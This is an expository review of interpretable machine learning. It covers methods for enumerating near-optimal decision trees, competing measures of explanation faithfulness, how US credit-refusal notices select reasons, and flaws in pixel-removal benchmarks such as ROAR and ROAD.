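SORTeD, the method by Arslan and colleagues, produces trees in order from best to worst. Suppose a split has two possible left subtrees, with objective values of 0.10 and 0.40, and two possible right subtrees, with values of 0.10 and 0.32, where lower is better. The best combination has a total of 0.20. SORTeD then compares the two combinations that replace one of its subtrees, which total 0.42 and 0.50, returns the one with the lower total and keeps the other for later. A user can stop after the best 100 trees without choosing a tolerance in advance. In tests on 30 datasets, SORTeD was up to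 100 times faster than TreeFARMS and used as little as a tenth of the memory.

PRAXIS, by Heile and colleagues, is faster still but may miss some trees. For each question, it completes both sides of the tree with a quick method related to SPLIT, the partly greedy algorithm. If the completed tree's objective value is above the threshold, PRAXIS discards the question. With a threshold of 0.309, it would reject a question whose two sides each add 0.16 to the objective value, even if a slower search could find a subtree that adds only 0.14 on one side. To reduce such errors, PRAXIS relaxes the limit on one side of a split whenever it finds a better subtree on the other.

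Heile and colleagues compared the methods at depth 5, with λ = 0.02 and a tolerance of 3%. Each run had up to 90 hours and 200 GB of memory.

| Dataset | Rows | Yes-or-no features | TreeFARMS | SORTeD | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 s, 3.7 GB | 7 s, 0.16 GB | 0.09 s, 0.13 GB |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 553 s, 28 GB | 683 s, 1.1 GB | 0.8 s, 0.29 GB |
| Taxi | 1,224,158 | 27 | 12.5 s, 2.9 GB | 365 s, 3.3 GB | 1.2 s, 0.89 GB |
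| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | Unfinished | 34 hours, 22 GB | 35 s, 0.28 GB |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | Unfinished | Unfinished | 40 minutes, 22 GB |

TreeFARMS finished on only four of the 24 datasets in the main comparison, but it was faster than SORTeD on three of those four. SORTeD's speed advantage therefore depends on the dataset.

Recall is the share of the true Rashomon set that an approximate method finds. Heile and colleagues could check it only on the 22 datasets where an exact method finished. On these, PRAXIS had an average recall of at least 0.984, and usually 1. Its recall on the hardest datasets, such as Higgs, remains unknown, but every tree it returns meets the given threshold.

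Liu and Lodi adapted their GPU search to sparse linear models in a similar way. Their program keeps any branch that might contain a model within the tolerance and records which features each good model uses. If there are too many good models, the program can certify a fixed number of the best ones instead.

### What coarse intervals miss

All three tree methods need yes-or-no features, as do most exact searches for a single tree. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first method that lists the full Rashomon set while using the order of numerical values. It skips thresholds much as ConTree does, but only those that can't produce a tree within the tolerance.

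The table compares run times when the methods could use every possible threshold. The approximate version uses a quick method to evaluate each split, as PRAXIS does.

| Dataset | Possible thresholds | SORTeD | ArborEnum, exact | ArborEnum, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike | 279 | 24 hours | 23 minutes | 8 seconds |
| Bank | 9,530 | Unfinished | 5.8 hours | 6 seconds |
| Adult | 27,237 | Unfinished | 39 hours | 5 minutes |

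At λ = 0.02, the approximate version had perfect recall on all 20 datasets, measured against the best method that finished. At λ = 0.005, its lowest average recall was 0.945, on the Pol dataset. Raising the tolerance from 3% to 3.75% recovered the missing trees and took about five and a half minutes in total, while the exact version took 27 hours. Heile and colleagues report that ArborEnum also used less memory than earlier methods on almost all datasets.

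To see what coarse intervals miss, they started with no thresholds for numerical features on eight datasets and gradually added them. The number of good trees kept growing, as did the number of cases on which they disagreed. Most of the features used in good trees appeared early, but on some datasets new ones appeared late in the run.

The missed disagreements could matter to individual patients. If an analyst lets trees split age only at 50, every tree that splits on age will put a 51-year-old in the older group. A tree that splits at 52 might be just as accurate and give that patient the opposite prediction. The analyst would wrongly conclude that the good models agree about that patient.

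### Too many models to inspect

Xin and colleagues found that the COMPAS data have about 10¹² trees within 15% of the best objective at λ = 0.005. A person looking at one tree per second would need about 32,000 years to see them all. A computer can sample the trees at random or rank them by a formal measure, but a person has to look at the trees to apply the cardiologist's unwritten criteria, so users have to narrow the set by formal criteria first. Arslan and colleagues consider sets of more than a million trees impractical for real-world analysis.

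Many of these trees are near-duplicates. In the hospital example, the Rashomon set at a tolerance of 3% contains only the two trees. At 10%, the threshold rises to 0.33 and admits eight more trees with three leaves each, but the ten trees make only four different sets of predictions. In some of the new trees, both branches of the second split give the same prediction. Counting trees therefore overstates how many distinct models a user can choose from.

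The example also shows how much depends on the tolerance, and there is no standard rule for choosing it. A proportional tolerance allows more extra mistakes on noisy data. With 1,000 patients, a 3% tolerance allows nine extra mistakes when the best objective is 0.30 but one when it is 0.05. An additive tolerance, which Babbar and colleagues use, allows the same number in both cases. The choice between them can affect comparisons of Rashomon set size across datasets. SORTeD can instead stop after a fixed number of trees, but that number is also arbitrary.

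A more principled tolerance would depend on how precisely the data can distinguish between models. With 1,000 test cases and an error rate near 30%, the typical sampling error is 1.4 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.9 points that a 3% tolerance allows, so models outside the set may be as good as those inside it.

The freedom to choose also makes it easier to pick a convenient model. Semenova, Rudin and Parr note that Rashomon sets are related to p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. A lender who searches 10 million trees for the fairest may pick one that looks fair only by luck. Testing that tree on new applicants whose data weren't used in the choice would expose this.

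New data don't help when someone deliberately chooses between models that really are equally accurate. A hospital manager who wants to order fewer scans for older patients could adopt the hypertension tree and truthfully say that no tree is more accurate. If the hospital also had to disclose that an equally accurate tree makes the opposite prediction for 40 of the 100 patients, doctors could order further tests for those patients instead of relying on the manager's chosen tree.

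## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Suppose a hospital uses the tree that predicts a stroke for everyone over 60. A 70-year-old with hypertension asks why the tree predicted a stroke for her, and a post-hoc explanation program gives her hypertension as the reason. Her doctor would find this convincing, since hypertension raises the risk of stroke. But the explanation is false, because the tree doesn't use blood pressure.

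An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model arrived at its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg complain in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) that researchers often don't say which of the two they are testing. They suggest that the worst case may be a judge relying on a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a recidivism prediction.

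"Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" argues that people's opinions of an explanation can only measure its plausibility, or how convincing it is, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness wouldn't need the explanation. It also argues that an explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. For example, a program could highlight random meaningful words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

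In real systems, too, an explanation can agree better with human judgment yet be less faithful to the model. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collected seven language datasets in which people had marked the text that supports each answer. It compared LIME with attention weights, the numbers in a neural network that control how much each word contributes to later calculations. Attention agreed with the human markings better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets. But on all seven, removing the words LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence more than removing those attention ranked highest. On a set of common-sense questions, LIME agreed with people slightly less than a random ranking did, yet removing its top words lowered confidence about three times as much as removing random ones.

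### Three measures of faithfulness

Anyone who reads the stroke tree can see that the explanation is false. With a black box, researchers usually have to change the input and observe how the output responds. Let s(x) be the score that the model gives to its own prediction for input x, such as a probability, and let R be a rationale. DeYoung and colleagues use two measures:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

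comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

A good rationale R has a low sufficiency score, because its features alone keep the model's score high, and a high comprehensiveness score, because removing them lowers the model's score.

For attributions, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure called infidelity. Let φ be the list of attributions and I the change to the input, so that the altered input is x − I. Then

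infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])².

The product φ · I is the sum of each feature's attribution times the amount that the feature changed. This is the fall in the score predicted from the attributions, and the square brackets contain the actual fall. Lower infidelity is better. The analyst chooses which changes to average over.

### How the measures conflict

Consider an invented model that scores patients for pneumonia using three yes-or-no findings: an abnormal X-ray (x1), an abnormal CT scan (x2) and a fever (x3). The formula is

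s = 0.8 × max(x1, x2) + 0.2 × x3.

One abnormal scan adds 0.8, and a second adds nothing. A patient with all three findings has a score of 1. We remove a finding by setting it to 0.

| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 0.2 | 0 |
| Fever | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| X-ray and CT scan | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| X-ray and fever | 0 | 0.2 |
| All three | 0 | 1 |

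The X-ray alone keeps the score at 0.8, so it is a much better rationale than fever on sufficiency. But fever is better on comprehensiveness, because removing the X-ray leaves the score unchanged while the CT scan still adds 0.8. Naming all three findings gives perfect results on both measures but doesn't show the doctor which findings mattered. Researchers therefore usually compare rationales of the same length.

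Infidelity can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, depending on which findings the analyst removes. Take the attributions (0, 0, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), listed in the order X-ray, CT scan, fever. If the analyst removes one finding at a time, the score falls by 0, 0 and 0.2, so the first explanation has an infidelity of 0 and the second has about 0.11. If the analyst instead removes both scans together, the score falls by 0.8, so the first explanation has an infidelity of 0.64 and the second has 0.

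Both lists come from standard methods. Occlusion removes each feature alone and records the effect, which gives (0, 0, 0.2). Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, average the effect of removing a feature over every possible order of removal. Removing the X-ray lowers the score by 0.8 if the CT scan has already been removed and has no effect otherwise, so its Shapley value is 0.4. Yeh and colleagues prove that occlusion and Shapley values each minimize infidelity for a suitable choice of changes. The analyst's choice of changes may therefore determine which method has lower infidelity.

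No attribution is exact for every change. If the analyst removes each finding alone and then the two scans together, and weights these four changes equally, the best attribution is about (0.27, 0.27, 0.2). It overstates the effect of removing either scan alone and understates the effect of removing both. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests of attributions typically assume that features contribute independently, which the two scans do not.

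Turning attributions into rationales usually means keeping the k features with the highest values, so k must also be chosen. With k = 1, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) scores better on sufficiency because its top feature is a scan, and (0, 0, 0.2) scores better on comprehensiveness because its top feature is fever. With k = 2, the first rationale contains both scans, the second contains one scan and fever, and both rankings reverse. DeYoung and colleagues set k to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset, and also average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

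*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of these three measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The paper constructs a model with four features and gives three attributions for one of its predictions. Each attribution is best on a different measure. Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so the conflict doesn't depend on the model behaving erratically.

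### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

Shanklin and colleagues describe measures of faithfulness with a single formula, which they call the faithfulness functional:

faithfulness of e = A [ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν.

In this formula, e is the explanation. The comparisons, ν, are the altered inputs used to test the model. The assessment, ℓ, measures how well the model's response to each input fits the explanation. The aggregation, A, combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging them. The researchers rewrote eight existing measures in this form and checked that each new version ranks every pair of explanations as the original does.

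| Measure | Comparisons | What counts in an explanation's favor | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Inputs with chosen changes | The attributions predict the change in score | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Sets with larger total attributions cause larger falls | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Rationale removed | The score falls | One comparison |
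| Area over the perturbation curve | More and more top-ranked features altered | The score falls early | Average |
| Prediction gap, important features | Noise added to top-ranked features | The score moves in either direction | Average |
| Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | The score stays high | One comparison |
| Insertion | Top-ranked pixels restored to a blurred image | The score rises early | Average |
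| Prediction gap, unimportant features | Noise added to the other features | The score barely moves | Average |

This makes it easier to see where two measures differ. In the pneumonia example, the two versions of infidelity use the same assessment and aggregation, so they conflict only because their comparisons differ. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness differ in both their comparisons and their assessments.

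The comparisons also depend on what replaces a removed feature. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with a model that adds up several terms, one of which is a feature with an average value of 2. In an average case, this feature contributes 2 relative to a baseline of 0, but nothing relative to the average. Koenen and Wright conclude that many attribution methods disagree because they measure different things, rather than because some give worse explanations.

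### Why measures of one thing can differ

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of disagreement, which are easier to see with a familiar concept such as poverty. People may disagree about what poverty is, for example whether it means a lack of money or of opportunity. People who agree that it means a lack of money may still need to decide whether a particular policy should count income before or after housing costs. And two surveys of income after housing costs may give different results because of sampling errors.

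Two people might disagree about the concept of faithfulness if one thinks the model's internal calculations must run through the explanation and the other only requires the score to fall without it. They disagree about specification when they differ on which precise claim to test in a given setting. The last kind of disagreement comes from error, as when two programs approximate the same average with different random samples.

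They argue that the eight measures differ in specification:

1. Every measure judges an explanation by the model's scores on the original input, on altered ones or on both. The measures therefore share a standard of accuracy.
2. They differ in the claim they test, the inputs they use to test it and the way they combine the results.
3. These differences aren't errors, because the measures would still disagree if one computed them all exactly.
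4. Only a definite claim can be accurate or inaccurate, and neither a rationale nor a list of attributions says which claim it is making.
5. Faithfulness is therefore one requirement that is incomplete until someone fixes the claim for a particular use.

The fourth step is persuasive. In the pneumonia example, the rationale "X-ray" could mean either that the X-ray is enough for a high score, which is true, or that the score depends on the X-ray, which is false. Sufficiency tests the first reading and comprehensiveness tests the second, and neither measure is mistaken.

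Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, called the requirement that explanations be faithful "vague and incomplete". They studied text classifiers in which one component selects some words and another makes the prediction from those words alone. Researchers regarded the selected words as a faithful explanation because the prediction used nothing else. But the first component can determine the answer itself and encode it in its selection, for example by selecting commas for one answer and periods for another. In a test on movie reviews, a separate program guessed one classifier's decisions from the positions of the selected words alone with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. This doesn't prove that the classifier used such a code, but under the usual definition its explanations would count as faithful even if it did.

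Jacovi and Goldberg propose making the model's process match what people take the explanation to mean. Shanklin and colleagues also ask what justifies that interpretation. The justification matters for a legal notice, because an applicant's first impression may differ from what the law requires the notice to state.

The first step is the weak point in their argument because the framework guarantees much of the agreement. It admits only measures that assess a fixed model by its scores, which excludes tests that retrain the model and accounts that require explanations to match the model's internal calculations. Suppose two decision trees test age and blood pressure in opposite orders but always make the same predictions. An accurate statement of which variable was tested first would differ between the trees, but no measure based on scores could be used to determine which statement was right.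 Disagreement about the concept may therefore be more common than the eight measures suggest. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to measures for attributions and rationales.

### One correct measure, or none?

If faithfulness had one correct measure, there would be no need to study the setting. An obvious candidate would require an explanation to be both sufficient and necessary. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) define such a score in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*. They convert sufficiency and necessity to a scale from 0 to 1 and take their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of the two.

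With comprehensiveness as the measure of necessity, their formula gives the pneumonia model's X-ray finding a score of 0, fever 0.26, the two scans together 0.66, and all three findings 0.77. The combined score thus ranks fever above the X-ray, although the X-ray alone accounts for most of the patient's score. This ranking might suit an engineer who wants to know what the prediction depends on, but not a doctor who wants to know which evidence would have been enough.

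Combining sufficiency and necessity into one score also doesn't settle how explanations compare. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for some models and inputs, an explanation's sufficiency or necessity can vary across the measure's full range, depending on which changes to the input are allowed. They therefore don't present their score as a replacement for choosing which changes to allow.

Azzolin and colleagues also argue that faithfulness is "not always a sensible design goal". Their proof is about graph neural networks, which make predictions about objects made of connected parts, such as molecules. They call an explanation strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does. If a network is injective, meaning that it never gives two different inputs the same internal representation, every part of a molecule can affect the output at least slightly.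 The only strictly faithful explanation of a prediction about the whole molecule is then the whole molecule, whatever the network has learned, and that explanation is useless.

This is a good objection to strict faithfulness, but it doesn't show that researchers should give up the notion. The result doesn't cover networks that first select part of the input and then predict from that part. Azzolin and colleagues also note that researchers can accept a smaller explanation that is faithful enough. Jacovi and Goldberg had recommended the same thing for a more general reason. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find a case where it fails. They wanted researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

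Some failures are also so serious that the choice of measure hardly matters. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) found that graph networks designed to explain themselves can give explanations plainly unrelated to how they make their predictions. Saying what is wrong with these explanations still requires some notion of faithfulness.

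### What US law requires when a lender refuses credit

Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on a case where the law requires explanations. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, a US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the "principal reasons" or tell them they can ask for the reasons. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the act, says the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and that lenders may not leave out a principal reason. Shanklin and colleagues reasonably read this as requiring faithfulness.

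The rule doesn't require lenders to explain in the notice how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or to use any particular method of choosing reasons. The official interpretation gives two examples of acceptable methods. A lender can name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people at or just above the passing score, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

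The notices have two main purposes. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, but this works only if a lender can't hide the real reason for a refusal behind a harmless one. The notices are also meant to help applicants improve their applications and correct errors in their records.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the rule, said in 2022 that lenders must give accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the law and the official interpretation still apply. In 2026 the bureau removed the "effects test", which covered practices with discriminatory effects even if the lender didn't intend them, but kept the requirement to send notices.

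### How a bank's procedure selects the reasons

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to write these notices for machine learning models, and the company later applied for a patent. As Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe it, the procedure works like this:

1. Choose a reference, which is a real or hypothetical applicant whom the model would approve.
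2. Group features that measure nearly the same thing, such as several counts of late payments.
3. Calculate the difference between the two applicants' log-odds of default (the logarithm of the odds).
4. Divide this difference among the groups with a method called Baseline Shapley, and name the groups with the largest shares.

With two factors, let f be the log-odds, a the applicant's values and r the reference's. The share of factor 1 is

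½ [f(a₁, a₂) − f(r₁, a₂)] + ½ [f(a₁, r₂) − f(r₁, r₂)].

Factor 1's share is the average effect of switching it from the reference's value to the applicant's, once with factor 2 at the applicant's value and once with factor 2 at the reference's. With more factors, the method averages over every order of switching them. The shares always add up to the whole difference between the model's outputs for the applicant and the reference.

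Nair and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on simulated data for 50,000 customers, with a neural network that refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 25%. Their reference was at the 75th percentile of every feature and had a risk of 1.6%. The table shows the results for two refused applicants.

| Group | Share for applicant with 29.4% risk | Share for applicant with 85.8% risk |
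|---|---|---|
| Time since first credit product | 1.925 (59.4%) | 1.785 (30.2%) |
| Recent credit inquiries | 1.173 (36.2%) | 0 |
| Balances | 0.126 (3.9%) | −0.328 (−5.5%) |
| Use of available credit | 0.018 (0.5%) | −0.018 (−0.3%) |
| Late payments | 0 | 4.476 (75.7%) |

The first applicant's notice would list a short credit history and recent inquiries, which are lenders' requests for someone's credit record. The second applicant's would list late payments and a short credit history.

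Grouping features can change which reasons appear in a notice. Without grouping, the second applicant's two largest shares were the number of accounts at least 30 days late (31.3%) and the total amount past due (28.9%). A two-reason notice would have listed late payments twice and left out credit history, at 26.5%. Another reason Nair and colleagues group features is that switching them one at a time can create unrealistic applicants, such as someone with four late accounts and nothing past due. A model may be unreliable for people unlike any in its training data.

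Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure amounts to a measure of faithfulness, since it ranks notices of a fixed length exactly as a version of faithfulness correlation does. That version replaces various sets of the applicant's factors with the reference's values and gives some sets more weight than others. A notice scores well if the log-odds of default fall more when the replaced set includes more of the factors the notice names. A bank that uses the procedure therefore relies on these particular comparisons and should be able to justify them.

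### Which choices can the bank justify?

The main reason given for a decision can depend on the reference applicant used for comparison. Suppose each year of credit history lowers the log-odds of default by 0.1 and each recent inquiry raises them by 0.3. A refused applicant has a three-year history and three inquiries. Compared with someone who has a 20-year history and no inquiries, the short history contributes 1.7 and the inquiries 0.9. Compared with someone who was barely approved with a four-year history and no inquiries, the history contributes only 0.1 and the inquiries still contribute 0.9.

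Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the passing score for three reasons. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. One of the official examples uses people at or just above the passing score. Applicants who want to qualify need to know where they fell short of the standard, which an excellent applicant far exceeds. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows a reference close to the passing score, but their demonstration uses one with a risk of 1.6%, far below the limit of 25%.

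This is a good argument for a nearby reference, though the legal part is weaker than the rest. The other official example compares the applicant with all applicants, so the rule permits a nearby reference but doesn't require one. The recommendation also doesn't specify which nearby reference to use. Nair and colleagues mention the point on the approval boundary closest to the applicant, but warn that the boundary is only an estimate and that each applicant would need a different reference. They also suggest a reference that differs from the applicant only in features the applicant can change. That might give useful advice, but it would assign no share to a short credit history even if that was a principal reason for the refusal, and the law doesn't allow a lender to omit a principal reason.

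The treatment of joint effects is harder to justify. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to the log-odds, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Baseline Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
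| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that gives two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, even though correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the record of credit use contained a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone counts the same 4 points twice, so the effects add up to 13.5 although the whole difference is only 9.5. When either of two problems is enough for a penalty, as with the two scans in the pneumonia model, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears to matter. Baseline Shapley would at least give each problem half the penalty.

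Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave this choice open. Dividing joint effects makes sense if "principal reasons" means the factors responsible for the largest shares of the difference, but the law doesn't define the term that way. The purpose of helping applicants counts against this reading but doesn't provide a better rule. Shanklin and colleagues also leave the procedure's assessment and aggregation for future work.

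Even a well-chosen ranking may not determine what the notice should say. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, a paper from October 2026, points out that a large share for a group such as credit card debt could reflect a high balance, a low limit or a high ratio of balance to limit, and an applicant would need to know which.

When the settings for an explanation are left open, lenders can pick the explanation that suits them. Azzolin and colleagues argue that banks which certify their explanations as faithful should disclose the settings they used. An applicant or regulator could then repeat the calculation with a different reference and see whether the reasons change, though disclosure wouldn't show that a setting is right.

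A lender can avoid the problem of joint effects by using an additive model. Nair and colleagues note that each factor's share of the difference in score is then simply its own term for the applicant minus the same term for the reference. In a scoring system without combined items, this is a difference in points. The lender still has to choose a reference and decide how many reasons to give.

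## Testing the measures of explanation quality

Researchers usually don't know the true explanation of a model's prediction, so they have no standard against which to check a measure of faithfulness. They have instead checked whether the measures give consistent results, looked for flaws in how they work, and built artificial models whose workings they know in full.

### Borrowing from psychological testing

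Psychologists have a similar problem, since nobody can look up a person's true level of anxiety. They call a test valid if it measures the intended quality and reliable if it gives consistent results. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. A scale that gives a different weight every minute can't be valid either. Psychologists can therefore rule out some bad tests by checking whether the results are consistent, without knowing the right answer.

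In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to measures of saliency maps. They trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes, such as frogs and ships, and used four attribution methods to explain its predictions for 10,000 test images. As a control, they added an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without using the network.

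They scored the maps in two ways. The area over the perturbation curve measures how far the network's confidence falls as they replace more pixels. A good map should produce a large fall when they start with its highest-ranked pixels and a small fall when they start with its lowest-ranked ones. For the other measure, they replaced one pixel at a time and correlated the fall in confidence with that pixel's attribution. They tried both measures with the average color and with random colors as replacements.

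Krippendorff's alpha measured how consistently the methods ranked from image to image. It is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often consider anything below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, partly because the edge detector ranked low fairly consistently on that measure. Without the edge detector, the highest value was 0.37.

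The best-scoring method also depended on the order of removal and the replacement color. When the researchers removed the highest-ranked pixels first, a simple gradient method scored best with the average color and SHAP scored best with random colors. When they removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, the edge detector scored best. Tomsett and colleagues explain that edge detectors rank plain areas such as sky last, and painting those areas in an average color removes little information. The two measures also disagreed, with a correlation between 0 and 0.34 for maps of the same type when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first.

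The researchers tested only one network on one task, so they conclude that such measures can be unreliable, not that they always are. Low agreement between images may also occur when a measure is reliable. If SHAP explains images of frogs better and another method explains images of ships better, even a perfect measure would rank the methods differently for each. The edge detector's win is harder to reconcile with a reliable measure, because a map that ignores the network can't be the most faithful account of it.

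### Removing pixels and training again

A photograph with half its pixels painted gray is unlike anything the network saw in training. The network's confidence may therefore fall because the picture is unfamiliar, even if the missing pixels didn't matter. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how strong this effect can be on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced a network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on pictures with 90% of the pixels replaced reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information, but the original network couldn't use it.

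Their solution is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the average color. Make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each copy, five times to average out chance differences.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The more it falls, the better the attribution method.

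A small artificial example shows why retraining helps. Only four of the 16 features carried information, and the researchers tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 useless features were gone.

In ROAR tests on three collections of photographs, the popular methods plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal. SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions for 15 noisy copies of an image, didn't beat the random ranking either. But a variant that squares the attributions before averaging them did far better than random.

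### What ROAR can get wrong

Retraining produces a different model from the one that needs explaining. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray and ignores a CT scan that carries the same information. A correct explanation would identify the X-ray as the input the network used. If one removes the X-ray and retrains, the new network learns to use the CT scan instead. Accuracy doesn't fall, so ROAR gives the correct explanation a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once the last redundant feature is gone. Such a drop can reveal that the features are redundant, but not which of them the original network used.

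The new network can also learn from the pattern of the missing pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a network that decides whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good attribution method highlights the object, so ROAR covers it with a gray patch. The retrained network can use the patch to tell which side the object was on, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the good method a bad score.

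They express this in terms of information. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the altered image. With I for the amount of shared information,

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side determines how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is what ROAR should measure, the information about the class that remains in the pixels given the mask. The second is the information about the class in the mask itself, and the third can cancel the second. In the left-or-right example, the pixels add nothing, the mask fully determines the class, and the third term is zero because the mask is visible in the image as a gray patch. The altered image therefore still contains all the information about the class.

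The leak is large in practice. On the same kind of small photographs that Tomsett and colleagues used, a network given only the masks from one method, and none of the pixels, identified the class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs.

Rong and colleagues therefore replaced each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors plus a little noise, which makes the replaced pixels much harder to spot. When a fixed color was used instead, rankings of attribution methods from removing the most important pixels first had almost no correlation with rankings from removing the least important first (−0.01). The new filling raised the correlation to 0.61. It also made retraining nearly unnecessary, because rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. Their method, ROAD, skips retraining and took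 33 seconds to evaluate one attribution method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

These results cast doubt on some earlier findings from ROAR. When the most important pixels were removed first, SmoothGrad ranked last among four variants of integrated gradients with the fixed color, but first with the new filling. Its poor score in the original ROAR experiments may therefore have come partly from the leak, although those experiments used different photographs.

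### Blurring improves the score

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a problem that ROAD doesn't solve. Their argument relies on the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing a message can't add information about its source. Blurring a saliency map without using the network or the image therefore can't add information about the network. But blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

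The likely reason is that using blurred maps removes pixels in solid blocks. Painting over a random rectangle covering half of each bird photograph reduced the retrained network's accuracy to 28%, while painting over the same number of scattered pixels left it at 71%. Neither choice of pixels used any information about the network. In the main experiments, the smoothness of a method's maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in its ROAR results.

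They also prove that an attribution map can get a better score by losing all its information about the model. Suppose there are two features, each a fair coin flip, and the label always equals the first. An attribution method selects the first feature for half of the models and the second for the other half, correctly in each case. If ROAR removes the selected feature, a retrained model can still be right 75% of the time. If a program that always selects the first feature replaces the method, the retrained model can be right only 50% of the time. The program gets the better score because the retrained model is less accurate, although the program's output never depends on the original model.

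The blurring experiment alone doesn't prove that ROAR is biased. Blurring adds no information, but it may bring a noisy map closer to the truth, just as the average of several noisy temperature readings is usually closer to the true temperature than any one reading. In that case, the blurred map deserves a better score. The random rectangles are more convincing evidence of bias because they aren't estimates of a true map. Song and colleagues suggest reporting the smoothness of each method's maps alongside its score, rather than abandoning ROAR.

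Researchers still use ROAD to support new methods. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that its method had the best overall ROAD score on three networks, and also tests whether the maps cover the object in the picture. Those tests avoid the problems of removing pixels, but they assume the network relies on the object, so a faithful map would fail them if the network recognized boats by the water around them.

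### Tests with known answers

Some researchers generate artificial data from a formula, train a model on the data and check whether explanations name the features in the formula. But the model may not have learned the formula. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset in which the label depends only on features A and B, but C and D are correlated with them. A model could use C and D instead and still be accurate. An explanation that correctly named C and D would then fail the test.

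Their benchmark makes this less likely by generating independent features, so a model cannot use one in place of another. The data form well-separated clusters, and which features affect the label in each cluster, and how strongly, is random. Agarwal and colleagues prove that any accurate model trained on these data must rely on the intended features. But Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) object in *XAI-Units* that the proof assumes the most accurate possible model, which ordinary training may not produce.

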